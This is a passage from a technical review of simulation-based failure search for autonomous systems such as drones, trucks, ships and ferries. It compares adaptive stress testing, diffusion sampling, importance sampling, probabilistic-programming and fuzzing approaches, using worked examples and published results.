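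The method's main weakness is the shape of its proposal distribution. Suppose the drone also failed after drifting 15 metres upwind. The best runs would then include drifts in both directions, so their gusts would average close to zero and the proposal distribution would barely move until chance shifted it one way. After that, the search would find failures in that direction only. The method can also produce extremely unlikely failures, as it did in the flight management comparison.

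### Learning a policy

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes the current situation and returns a distribution for the next disturbance. Policy-gradient methods run the simulator with values drawn from that distribution, and then make the values from good runs more likely. If the policy's distribution is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, and it drew the value x, one simple update is

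new m = m + η × A × (x − m) / σ²,

where η is a small learning rate and A is how much the run's total reward beat expectations. Suppose the drone's policy has a mean gust of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1, draws 1.3 metres, and the run scores 4 points better than expected. With η = 0.05 the mean moves to 0.66 metres. Gusts of 1.2 and 1.4 metres become more likely along with 1.3, although the search has tried neither. The same update would be useless on seeds.

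Single runs are noisy, so practical versions average over many runs and restrict the size of each change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update.

Soft actor-critic learns more from each simulation by storing past steps and training on them repeatedly. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward from a situation and a value, and the policy shifts towards values with high predicted reward. The method adds a bonus for randomness so that the policy doesn't settle too early. If the drone has drifted 9 metres after six gusts, a well-trained policy would choose 1.5 metres for each of the last four, or 2 metres if the drone has drifted only 7.

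The main advantage of a policy is that it responds to the situation. A tree search has to start over for each starting position, but a trained policy can produce a failure from starting positions that did not appear in training.

### Policies that cannot see the simulator's state

The recurrent network in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* sets the disturbances in the crosswalk scenario. Its only inputs are its own previous action and, in one version, the starting conditions.

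The study divided the starting conditions into 32 regions and ran the solvers from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision in 21 regions, a network with access to the state found one in 29, and a recurrent network without that access found one in 30. This suggests that access to the state contributed little to the learned solver's advantage in the earlier crosswalk comparison.

The version that also received the starting conditions trained once for the whole range, and its most likely collision was more likely than that of any solver trained on a single starting point. It found collisions at 25 of the 32 centres, compared with 21 for tree search. When the researchers sampled many starting points within each region, it found a collision in all 32, but the other solvers did not get those extra attempts, so the results at the centres are the fairer comparison.

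Sitorus and colleagues tried a similar approach at a much larger scale. Their policy steers two ships, choosing up to five waypoints for each, to make a third ship's collision avoidance system fail. They trained three solvers five times each, for ten million steps per run, and tested every policy on the same 100 traffic situations.

| Solver | Mean share of situations ending in a collision | Range over five runs | Mean training time |
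|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a recurrent network | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic without memory | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

The averages don't support Sitorus and colleagues' conclusion that memory helps with the limited observations, because the difference of 1.6 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4. The recurrent policy gave more consistent results, but five runs are too few to be sure of that either. Soft actor-critic was clearly worse, despite making about 40 times as many network updates.

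The policies also depended heavily on the system they had trained against. When the researchers changed the avoidance manoeuvre from a turn to starboard to a turn to port, the success rate of one recurrent policy fell from 68% to 19%. After another ten million training steps, with each version of the system used in half of the episodes, the policy's success rate was 55% against either version. An engineer who retests a modified ship with an old policy could easily mistake the drop to 19% for a safety improvement.

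These collision rates are also weak evidence of how likely a collision is at sea. The reward contains a likelihood only for the change between successive steering angles, so it favours smooth courses. A separate term rewards the other ships for aiming at an interception. No part of the reward measures how often a real captain would steer smoothly into another ship's path. NASA discourages custom reward terms because they can destabilise learning or stop the search from targeting the most likely failure.

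### Sampling many kinds of failure with a diffusion model

Reinforcement learning under the AST reward tends towards one failure, because only one failure is the most likely. An engineer who wants the whole range needs a solver that represents several clusters of failures at once. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) does this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through a series of small corrections. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe the procedure:

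1. Run the simulator with disturbances from the environment distribution, and train the model to generate a disturbance path for a given miss distance.
2. Ask the model for paths with miss distances between failure and the current threshold.
3. Simulate these paths and record their true miss distances, since the model often gets them wrong.
4. Lower the threshold so that only the closest 30% or 50% of the new paths fall below it.
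5. Retrain the model on all the stored paths below the threshold, and return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The procedure uses the environment distribution only in step 1. The later steps select paths by miss distance, without the likelihood weights used in the cross-entropy method. The generated failures are therefore plausible to the extent that the model's paths still resemble its first training data, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

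Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with the cross-entropy method and AST, giving all three the same number of simulations. They measured coverage, the share of known failures that have a generated failure close by. In a simulated Moon landing with 400 noise values per run, the true failure probability was 5.6 in 10 million. After 100,000 simulations, 67% of the runs generated by DiFS failed, and its coverage was 0.88. The AST policy caused failures in 91% of runs, but its coverage was only 0.03 because it kept repeating nearly the same failure. The cross-entropy method found no failures. In an F-16 ground avoidance test with 1,200 values per run, coverage was 0.98 for DiFS, 0.34 for the cross-entropy method and 0.002 for AST.

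*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting positions. A simulated car crosses an intersection using noisy measurements of one other car. To find the true failures, the team ran up to 707 million random simulations per scenario, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

| Other car comes from | True failures per million runs | Failing share, cross-entropy | Failing share, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion |
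|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 0% | 21.3% | none | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The diffusion model did best where failures were rarest. From the north, where failures were most common, only 0.48% of its runs failed after 90 hours of training, about six times the rate of plain sampling. The cross-entropy method produced a higher share of failing runs there, but concentrated on a kind of collision that was uncommon among the true failures. From the east, it also produced too many collisions that hardly ever occur by chance. The share of failing runs alone would not have revealed either problem, and an engineer without millions of random runs for comparison cannot measure coverage.

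### Estimating the failure probability from a found failure

Once the search has found a likely failure, importance sampling can turn it into an estimate of the failure probability. The engineer draws disturbances from a distribution q centred on the failure, and corrects for the change by weighting each failing run:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failing runs.

For the drone, q draws each gust from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 metres and standard deviation 1 metre. About half of these runs fail. A run with total drift S has weight p/q = exp(11.25 − 1.5 S), so a failure that drifts exactly 15 metres has a weight of 1.3 in 100,000, and one that drifts 18 metres has a weight of 1.4 in 10 million. Averaging the weights over all runs, with runs that don't fail counted as zero, gives a failure probability of 1.05 in a million.

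Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 540 runs this way, compared with about 95 million for Monte Carlo sampling. At one second per run, the engineer could finish in nine minutes instead of three years.

This only works if q is centred on the right failure. A run with one gust of 6 metres and nine of 1 metre also drifts exactly 15 metres. If q is centred on that run, half of the runs drawn still fail, so nothing looks wrong. But a 10% standard error would take about 3.8 trillion runs, some 40,000 times as many as Monte Carlo sampling needs. Almost all the failing runs get tiny weights, and the estimate depends on a few with enormous weights. A sample of 540 runs will probably not include those few, so its estimate would usually be far too low.

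In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) ran into this problem on an example much like the drone one. A small aircraft approaches a runway for ten steps while gusts push it sideways, and it fails if it lands too far from the centreline on either side. The exact failure probability is 4.0 in 10 trillion. They trained a soft actor-critic policy for 25,000 episodes, then sampled around the policy's choices 10 million times. Their estimate of the failure probability was 3.3 in 10 trillion, only 19% too low, but its standard error was about 42% of the estimate.

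The drone case gave a better result with far fewer runs, and I suspect the starting position explains much of the difference. Lipkis and Agogino shifted the gust distribution towards failure but drew the aircraft's initial offset from its ordinary distribution. Under their parameters, the most likely failures start about 5.3 standard deviations off the centreline, and 10 million draws contain only one or two offsets that large. Shifting the offset distribution as well, and correcting the weight to match, should help a lot.

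They report that incompletely trained policies consistently underestimate the failure probability. Missing a second kind of failure has the same effect. If the drone could also fail upwind, sampling around +1.5 metres would give half the true probability, with a standard error that still looked fine. Sampling around both failures, with one chosen at the start of each run, fixes this. Choosing again at every step would mix gusts of +1.5 and −1.5 metres, which mostly cancel out.

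### The search on a commercial truck

The study by Warner and colleagues is the best evidence so far on how these solvers perform against a commercial product. It tested truck software from Torc Robotics in a highway cut-in scenario. The position errors allowed by the safety specification were severe enough that a standard academic driver model crashed in 40.1% of random runs. The commercial software crashed in none of 2,000, so its failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

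Both AST, with soft actor-critic, and DiFS trained for 1,000 episodes before the evaluation in this table.

| | Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Mean log-probability of the collisions | none | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | none | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Cost per collision including training | none | about $0.06 | about $2.25 |

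Warner and colleagues give the first cost figure, which covers only evaluation. The last row adds the cost of training at the same $1.20 per hour. Even with training included, both methods are cheap. The random runs cost about $31 and found no failures.

The AST collisions had much lower log-probabilities than the DiFS ones, although the other results favor AST. Taken at face value, the difference of 1,379 means that the AST collisions were about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely. This is odd, because AST is the method that rewards likely failures, and it suggests that training stopped long before the policy had found the most likely failure.

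Other results in the study also suggest this. The average AST collision during training had a log-probability of −4,506, so the policy had been improving. When the researchers analysed 300 AST failures, they repeatedly found the same pattern, which they call mode collapse. AST used the noise to shift the other vehicle to the right, which served no useful purpose, and then to the left, which made the truck crash. They think AST shifted it to the right because it was trying to maximise log-probability and reward. But under a noise model centred on zero, any unnecessary shift lowers the log-probability, so a fully trained policy should have dropped it.

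DiFS found fewer collisions, nine in all, but they were more informative. In four of them, avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which is beyond the truck's capability. The researchers classed the other five as failures of the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision.

### Failures too improbable to matter

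The truck results point to the main danger of setting values directly. A seed search will never return a 15-metre gust, but a search over values can try one on its first run. A team may then spend weeks fixing a failure that will never happen.

A long run can be very implausible even when none of its noise values is extreme enough to notice. Suppose a run has 1,000 noise values and the search shifts each by 1.5 standard deviations. Each value looks ordinary on its own, because random noise is at least that large in a given direction about one time in 15. Together, the shifts lower the run's log-likelihood by 1,125. Detecting the problem requires comparing the total log-likelihood with a reference value.

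A windless run is a poor comparison because random runs are never that calm. If a run contains k independent normal values, its log-likelihood relative to the most likely run averages −k/2, with a standard deviation of √(k/2). A random drone run therefore scores about −5, give or take 2.2. Drone failures that occur by chance average −16.7, lower than the most likely failure at −11.25, because their gusts are uneven. A search result of −16 is therefore plausible for the drone, but −40 is not.

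The totals are comparable only if they cover the same number of steps. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS failures as about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs, but their Monte Carlo totals cover whole runs, while the collision totals stop at the crash. They do not say how many steps came before the crash. If distances are in metres and the other vehicle is 50 metres ahead, ordinary noise adds about −1.9 per step. Over 800 steps this comes to about −1,540, and the DiFS average of −1,491 would be unremarkable. Over 400 steps it comes to about −770, and the same average would be about 36 standard deviations below what ordinary noise would give. An engineer can avoid the ambiguity by cutting the random runs at the step where the failure occurred.

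The raw density of a failure can't replace this comparison. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can mistake a tiny density for a tiny risk, and the density also depends on the units used. The density of the drone's most likely failure is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ with gusts in metres and 10²⁰ times smaller with gusts in centimetres, but the failure probability is one in a million in both cases.

The failure bonus limits how improbable a failure the search will accept. NASA's rule of 12.5 points per step gave the drone a bonus of 125. The rule applies to each disturbance value, so the truck, with two noise values per step, would need 25 points per step. The drone's best harmless run scores −10, so with a bonus of B the search prefers any failure with a log-likelihood above −(10 + B) to that run. At 125, that includes an implausible single gust of 15 metres, which has a log-likelihood of −112.5. The most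 likely failure still ranks first, but a search that stops early may return the gust instead. It makes sense to find a first failure with a large bonus and then lower the bonus. With a bonus of 10, the drone search would reject any failure with a log-likelihood below −20.

The truck team saw a similar trade-off when they varied the fixed penalty for a run without a collision. With a penalty of 10,000, AST caused collisions in 96% of runs, at an average log-probability of −5,360. With a penalty of 1,000, it caused collisions in only 72% of runs, but the average log-probability rose to −2,124. The results for penalties in between did not follow a smooth trend, and each came from only 300 training episodes, so the best setting for another system could be quite different.

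Bounds on the disturbance values rule out failures that depend on extreme disturbances, but a tight bound can also hide real failures. In the taxiing experiment, tree search found no failure when pixels could change by at most 0.027, but found one when the limit was 0.028. The reported log-likelihoods imply a standard deviation of 0.01, so the controller would have looked safe with a limit of 2.7 standard deviations but not with one of 2.8. If the disturbances in a returned failure stay at the bound for many steps in a row, the engineer should widen the bound and search again.

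With disturbance values, unlike seeds, the engineer can also shrink the whole path slightly and check with one more run whether it still causes a failure. If the drone search returned ten gusts of 1.8 metres, shrinking them by 15% would leave a drift of 15.3 metres, still a failure, and raise the log-likelihood from −16.2 to −11.7. Setting one stretch of the path to zero would likewise have shown whether the truck needed the shift to the right.

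A failure can also score low because of the distribution rather than the search. In the Moon landing, the failures that DiFS found were mostly constant errors in the measured position and angle. A model with independent noise gives such errors far too low a probability. Before dismissing such a failure, the engineer should score it again under a distribution that allows errors to persist.

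## Controlling individual random draws and latent noise

A search can't adjust seeds gradually, and controlling disturbance values requires a written distribution and code that accepts the values. Several options lie between these two. Most keep the simulator's own distributions and let the search control the random numbers used to sample from them.

### Setting the uniform numbers

Most simulators build every random quantity from numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The search can supply these uniform numbers, written u, in place of the generator. The simulator then converts each one with the inverse distribution function, which returns the value that a share u of all draws fall below. For the drone, u = 0.5 gives no wind, and u = 0.933 at every step gives gusts of 1.5 metres. (The fourth decimal matters at the failure line. With 0.9330 the drone stops 1.5 centimetres short of 15 metres,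 and with 0.9332 it just gets there.)

The engineer replaces only the function that returns random numbers and leaves the distributions where they are in the code. The search also can't generate an impossible disturbance. For example, the Lincoln Laboratory aircraft model never produces a climb rate of 200 feet per minute, so no value of u leads to one.

A small change in u usually makes a small change in the run, because the inverse function of a continuous distribution has no jumps. Raising u from 0.933 to 0.943, for example, strengthens the gust by 8 centimetres. But the function is very steep in the far tail. A 5-metre gust needs u = 0.9999997, and lowering u by one millionth weakens the gust to 4.7 metres. If the simulator stores u in single precision, the largest value below 1 limits the gust to about 5.3 metres. It is better to let the search choose a standard normal value z and convert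 it to u.

All values of u are equally likely, so every run has the same density in u, and that density can't be used to rank ten gusts of 1.5 metres above one of 6 metres and nine of 1. Scoring z instead fixes this for the drone, where z is the gust in metres, but for other distributions it can change the ranking. Under the Laplace distribution, ten gusts of 1.5 metres and a single gust of 15 metres both score −21.2 in metres, but they score −12.1 and −19.1 in z. Both rankings are valid because a density depends on the scale, but an engineer who wants the most likely failure in physical terms still needs the simulator to report p(x | s).

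All of this assumes that each number always controls the same disturbance. Suppose the drone simulator first decides whether a bird flies past, with a probability of 10%, and draws two more numbers for the bird's path if it does. Lowering that first u from 0.101 to 0.099 adds the bird, and its path uses the next two numbers in the list. Every later disturbance then uses a number two places further along, so a number chosen to make a strong gust may now set a sensor error.

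Rejection sampling causes the same shift. It draws a candidate, tests it, and draws again if the test fails, so a tiny change can turn one draw into two. The standard normal generators in Julia and NumPy both work this way, so the engineer has to replace them with the inverse function before the search can vary u smoothly.

### Taking over named draws

The shift disappears if every draw has a name and the search stores its values by name instead of by position. Probabilistic programming systems do this. They run a program that makes random choices and record or replace each one, usually to work out which choices could explain an observation.

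*Etalumis* (Baydin, Shao and colleagues, 2019) connected such a system to Sherpa, a particle-collision simulator with nearly a million lines of C++. Whenever Sherpa needs a random number, it sends the controller the draw's address and distribution, then waits for a value. The controller can sample from that distribution or a different one. The paper's runs encountered about 25,000 random variables. Each address consists of the chain of function calls that led to the draw and a counter that separates repeated draws at the same place. In the drone simulator, the bird's two numbers would have their own addresses, so they would not change the gusts.

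The controller also receives each distribution with the request, so it can compute the likelihood without anyone adding up the log densities by hand.

The owner of the simulator has up to four things to change:

- **The random number calls.** Sherpa already had an interface for outside generators, so the team could redirect every call at once. In their work on malaria simulators, Gram-Hansen, Schröder de Witt and colleagues (2019), in *Hijacking Malaria Simulators with Probabilistic Programming*, replaced each distribution object from the Boost library with an equivalent that asks the controller for a value.
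- **The entry point.** The controller has to start the runs, so a special function takes the place of the program's `main`.
- **Draws that hide their distribution.** Sherpa requests only uniform numbers and converts them afterwards, which brings back the problem of equal densities. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2018), an earlier report on the Sherpa work, describes rewriting one important draw, the choice of how a particle decays, so that it reported its real probabilities.
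- **Rejection loops.** These can make any number of draws. The Sherpa team marked the long-running ones and let the simulator sample them as usual.

Some languages make the first change harder. Racket's standard library lets programs replace its random number generator, but *Proceedings of the 2020 Scheme and Functional Programming Workshop* (2021) explains that the replacement must be a generator the library created. The owner would therefore have to edit the individual calls.

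None of these projects looked for failures, but their methods need little change to do so. The engineer can treat "the run ends in failure" as the observation and infer which draws explain it. This produces a sample of failures in proportion to how often they occur by chance. For the drone, the sampled failures have an average log-likelihood of −16.7, while adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure, which has a log-likelihood of −11.25.

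The number of runs is the main obstacle. The Sherpa team's reference method, which changes one run a little at a time, needed about 100,000 runs for each independent sample. Their example took 7.7 million runs and 115 hours, which was possible only because each run took about a twentieth of a second. At five minutes per run, one independent sample would take almost a year. A trained network that proposed values for the draws gave similar answers in under 30 minutes on 20 machines, excluding training time.

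Recording every draw can also produce too much data. A malaria simulation of 5,000 people over three years generates about four terabytes, so Gram-Hansen and colleagues had to analyse the draws during the run instead of saving them.

### Mutating a stream of choices

Software testers use a similar interface for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash or misbehave. Random strings are useless for testing a compiler because nearly all of them fail the first syntax check, so testers write a generator that makes random but valid programs. Zest, a tool by Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues, feeds such a generator from a stored list of bytes instead of a random source. Each random choice in the generator reads the next byte or bytes, and Zest searches by changing bytes and keeping the lists that reach new code. On five Java programs, Zest covered between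 1.03 and 2.81 times as many branches in the later processing stages as the tools it was compared with, and the team found ten new bugs.

For the drone, the list could hold four bytes per gust. Altering the first byte can change the gust by metres, while altering the last changes a 1.5-metre gust by less than half a micrometre. Random byte changes therefore produce steps of very different sizes, which a search over seeds can't do.

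Changing one draw can still change what the later draws control. Testers call this the havoc effect and have measured it. *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing (Registered Report)* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a generator that builds small trees from a list of bytes. Changing the fifth byte altered the number stored in one leaf, but changing the first byte removed a branch, so the later bytes fed different choices and half of the list went unused.

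The team then measured how much of the generated input each mutation changed, using seven Java programs. With the JavaScript generator, most changes were very small or very large. With the XML generator, there was no peak at the large end. So how destructive the mutations are depends heavily on how the generator is written, and the same is presumably true of simulators.

One remedy is to file each byte under its place in the code, much like an address in Etalumis. Li, Huang and colleagues compared this method, called EI, with Zest on a toy error that required the generator to drop an early branch while keeping a later choice. EI found the error in all 1,000 trials and Zest in 79% of them. On Closure, a real JavaScript compiler, the difference nearly vanished:

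| Tool | What it changes | Branches covered in 24 hours | Runs, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zest | Bytes by position | 24,203 | 5.5 |
| EI | Bytes by place in the code | 24,252 | 5.6 |
| Zeugma | Single bytes, and blocks from matching function calls | 24,990 | 10.4 |
| BeDivFuzz | Choices that set the input's structure | 23,809 | 4.7 |

Zeugma's lead may come from its speed, since it made almost twice as many runs. The full study, *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing* (2025), found that the more careful tools can reach significantly more code but require substantial computation. It also found that destructive mutations remained useful for discovering new behaviour. The same seems plausible for simulators, where a large jump could find a second kind of failure and small changes would be better for making a known failure more likely.

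A mutation disturbs only the choices that come after it, so the havoc effect causes little trouble for a search that builds a run from the start, such as the tree search on ACAS X. It causes a lot of trouble for someone trying to weaken the first gust in a failure already found, because the rest of the run comes after that gust.

Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, had an AI coding agent read the tested program and write a generator for it. These generators covered more code than human-written ones on six of seven programs, and steering them by coverage typically added less than 3% over plain random sampling. Fuzzing for code coverage doesn't have to preserve an environment distribution, so this result doesn't show that engineers searching simulations for failures should improve the environment and neglect the search. A generator that makes 15 metres of drift common has changed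 the distribution, and its failures then need scoring under the original one.

Choice streams also make it easier to simplify a failure. Hypothesis, a Python testing library, deletes or simplifies choices and then regenerates the test, so every candidate is still valid. MacIver and Donaldson describe the method in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*. An engineer who borrows it should make sure that the simplest choices produce calm conditions. If the reducer lowers each choice towards zero and the simulator uses that value as the uniform draw u, the result is a violent upwind gust.

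### Searching the noise of a learned model

A learned traffic or video model also turns simple random numbers into a scene. Its input noise, often called the latent and written z, usually consists of independent standard normal values. All the complexity, such as how drivers brake or merge, comes from the trained network. A search can keep the network fixed and choose z. The log-likelihood of z is then the sum of −z²/2 over all its values, up to a constant. Diffusion-based failure sampling instead retrains its network on the failures it finds.

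A reinforcement learning agent can choose the noise as its action. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) does this with soft actor-critic to improve a robot's movements. The policy network gives the same output for the same situation and noise, a property that a failure search also needs.

STRIVE, an early driving example, follows gradients through a learned traffic model to find a latent that leads to a collision. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) compares a new generator with STRIVE and suggests that the learned model constrains the search too weakly. It adds that the search doesn't account for how dangerous situations are distributed in reality.

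*StressDream* (2026) applies the idea to video models of driving and of robot arms. An engineer describes a failure in words, and the search keeps the robot's planned actions fixed while adjusting the noise until the video shows that failure. This can expose a bad plan without repeated trials on hardware. But in the driving videos, picture quality tended to fall in the later steps of the search, so the strongest failures may also be the least believable.

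A related method adjusts the scene at each denoising step instead of choosing the noise at the start. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) used it against three simple planners. A car driving at constant velocity caused a collision in 17.3% of the generated scenes, up from 8.0% of the original ones, while collisions caused by others fell from 10.4% to 6.3%. For a car that replayed its recorded path, at-fault collisions rose from 0.02% to 19.5%, but a replayed car can't brake, so this is weak evidence about a real planner. For a standard car-following model, the share of scenes that came within one second of a collision rose from 6.5% to 18.6%.

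Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, estimate failure probabilities in the latent space. A normalizing flow is a network that maps latent variables to outcomes and back, and gives an exact density for each outcome. They trained flows on simulated runs, including 100,000 of a small robot and 500,000 of a racing car. They then mapped known failures back into the latent space, drew the smallest ellipsoid around them, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of landing inside it. They report that this takes fewer samples and covers more of the failures than applying the same methods directly to the outcomes.

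The search takes little compute because it never runs the simulator, but this also means it can't detect when the ellipsoid contains harmless outcomes or when the flow is wrong in the tail. For the drone, 100,000 training runs have only a 10% chance of containing any failure, so the flow would mostly be extrapolating in the region where failures occur.

### When a likely latent gives an unrealistic scene

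A high density in z doesn't guarantee a realistic scene. One reason is that the latent distribution has a single peak, while real behaviour often falls into separate groups. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to its left or 2 metres to its right, equally often. A network with one latent value might learn to go left for negative z and right for positive z. Its output changes continuously with z, so some values in between must send the car straight at the obstacle. If the car's position changes by at most 20 metres per unit of z, the middle 2 metres take up at least a tenth of a unit around z = 0, the value with the highest density, and about 4% or more of all samples land there.

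With many latent values, z = 0 is also far from anything the network saw in training. A vector of a thousand standard normal values has a length of 31.6, give or take 0.7, and a log-likelihood of −500, give or take 22, relative to all zeros. A search that rewards likelihood without limit will move z towards zero and return a scene with a far higher likelihood than any ordinary one. The engineer should accept only latents whose log-likelihood is in the normal range, roughly −545 to −455 here. This check isn't sufficient, because a thousand values all equal to 1 have the typical length and pass it, even though no training run ever contained such a pattern.

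Longer searches have more chances to find the network's mistakes. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested this with robot actions instead of noise. In each of 30 rounds, the cross-entropy method tried 300 action sequences on a learned model, and the researchers then ran the resulting plan in the true simulator. A longer search could replace a working plan with one that worked only in the model, and no score they tried reliably distinguished the two. A failure search would presumably exploit the same kind of error and produce a false failure.

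Learned models are also weak at simulating failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven of them on how and when robots fail, and found substantial gaps. If possible, the engineer should therefore rebuild each failure in a conventional simulator. Where none exists, a check from *Where World Models Break* (2026) can help. It looks for the model's own prediction errors and confirms them with different seeds and slightly different valid inputs. A collision that vanishes when the other car starts 10 centimetres further back is more likely to be an artifact of the network.

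### Setting a few disturbances and seeding the rest

An engineer can use different kinds of control for different disturbances. In the Sherpa work, the network could control a chosen set of addresses while the simulator sampled the rest from their usual distributions. The same split suits a driving simulator in which the search sets one car's cut-in and a seed produces the distant traffic and camera noise.

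The split saves modelling work, since only the chosen disturbances need code that accepts values. It can also reduce the number of runs that importance sampling needs. Suppose the drone simulator draws 1,000 sensor values that have no effect on the drift. These values cancel out of the weights when the simulator draws them as usual, but if the search shifts each one by a tenth of a standard deviation, the weights vary so much that the estimate needs over 20,000 times as many runs.

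If the search doesn't control a disturbance that matters, it needs more extreme, less likely values of the others to cause a failure. If it sets the drone's first five gusts to 1.5 metres each and leaves the other five random, only about one run in 2,500 fails. For half the runs to fail, the first five gusts would have to be 3 metres each, with a log-likelihood of −22.5.

One way to choose is to collect some failures and look at what they have in common. Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation, to the truck's simulated collisions. Replaying these patterns, which they call eigenfailures, caused collisions in the same scenarios and in similar ones. A later search could set the strengths of a few patterns instead of hundreds of noise values.

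Learned traffic models may already separate the randomness an adversary would control from the randomness it would leave to a seed. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give each simulated road user a normally distributed latent for its behaviour, separate from the noise that generates its exact path. They built this to steer traffic, not to search for failures, but a search could set the behaviour of one aggressive driver and seed everything else.

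If the search uses one fixed seed, the same values always get the same score, but a failure may depend on that seed. Fresh seeds avoid this but make the score noisy. A reasonable compromise is to search with a fixed seed, then rerun the best failures with about 60 fresh seeds to estimate how often they recur. The gusts and the seeded draws should use separate random streams, so that controlling one doesn't change the other.

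The search should not choose seeds by their scores unless the simulator also reports the likelihood of the draws those seeds produce. Without it, the likelihood is only partial, which is as misleading here as in a pure seed search.

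## Comparing the two choices on the same system

When Vatle and colleagues published their ferry study in June 2024, they knew of no earlier experiment comparing seeds with disturbance values. Their two searches found almost the same number of failures. The study shows that both kinds of search can make a real planner fail, but its 100,000 simulated episodes make it look like much stronger evidence than it is about which kind is better.

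### The milliAmpere 2 ferry

The milliAmpere 2 is an autonomous electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022. The system under test was an earlier version of its navigation software. The planner follows a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, up to 1.2 metres per second. It updates its data on the other vessels every four seconds.

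In the comparison scenario, a faster vessel starts on the ferry's starboard side, and each episode lasts up to 100 seconds. A failure occurs when the moving ferry enters a diamond-shaped zone, 55 metres long and 45 metres wide, around the other vessel. The zone allows for the size of both vessels plus a safety margin, so some of these "collisions" would be near misses in reality.

Once per second, the search chooses three kinds of disturbance:

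- **Speed:** the other vessel's target speed follows a truncated normal distribution, centred on whatever speed the engineer considers most likely.
- **Heading:** its target heading also follows a truncated normal distribution, centred on its initial heading.
- **Sensor noise:** the error in the planner's estimate of the other vessel comes from normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They feed a Gauss–Markov process, in which each error depends partly on the previous one.

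Vatle and colleagues built two versions of the test, which they call B-MAST and G-MAST.

| | Seeds (B-MAST) | Disturbance values (G-MAST) |
|---|---|---|
| Search sends | One seed per second | Speed, heading and sensor noise |
| State returned to the search | None | Position and heading of every vessel |
| Likelihood calculated by | The simulator | The reward function |
| Failures in 50,000 episodes | 4,035 (8.1%) | 4,493 (9.0%) |

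In one failure that the value search found, the other vessel was heading almost due west until second 53, when it turned south towards the ferry, hitting it at second 60. At its final speed, the vessel covers about 32 metres in seven seconds, while the ferry can cover at most 8, so a planner that can only change the ferry's speed has little chance of avoiding the collision. Vatle and colleagues admit that the other vessels often behaved irrationally and that the realism of the failures is debatable.

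### What the ferry counts support

The value search found 11% more failures. A two-proportion test, which treats every episode as an independent trial, gives a z-value of about 5.2, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in ten million comparisons.

But the episodes are not independent, because an adaptive search that has found one failure tends to return to it. If failures came in groups of seven near-copies, the 4,035 failures would carry as much information as 576 independent ones. The z-value would drop to 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

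The effective sample size is one search per side. To know whether 9.0% is reliably higher than 8.1%, an engineer has to know how much the rate varies when the same search runs again. If the standard deviation across repeated searches were more than about a third of a percentage point, the gap would not be significant, and that much variation is plausible.

The paper also gives no failure rate for plain Monte Carlo sampling, so we can't tell how much either search gained. The seed search gained nothing if random traffic causes a failure in 8% of episodes, but it improved on chance a hundredfold if that rate is 0.08%. A high baseline is plausible because the failure zone is large and the researchers made the distributions wide enough to produce extreme speeds and headings fairly often. A rate of 8% or 9% is also low for a search that keeps returning to the failures it finds, given that the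 tree search on flight plans reached 88%. AdaStress, the package used in the ferry study, includes a Monte Carlo search, which NASA recommends as a baseline. With 2,000 random episodes, the team could have measured a rate of 8% to within about 1.2 percentage points.

The two versions may also have differed in ways unrelated to the search. Vatle and colleagues write that both drew disturbances from "the same types of distributions", but the means, limits and standard deviations may not all have matched. A small mismatch could produce an 11% gap, because the failure probability can be very sensitive to the spread of the disturbances, as it is for the drifting drone.

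The printed reward for the seed version also has a problem, because it applies the miss-distance penalty whenever the run has ended *or* no failure has occurred, while the value version requires both. As printed, the formula would give the seed search that penalty at every harmless step and never the log-likelihood. This is probably a misprint, since Vatle and colleagues say that both versions calculate the reward in the same way. If the code contained the same error, the two searches optimized different rewards.

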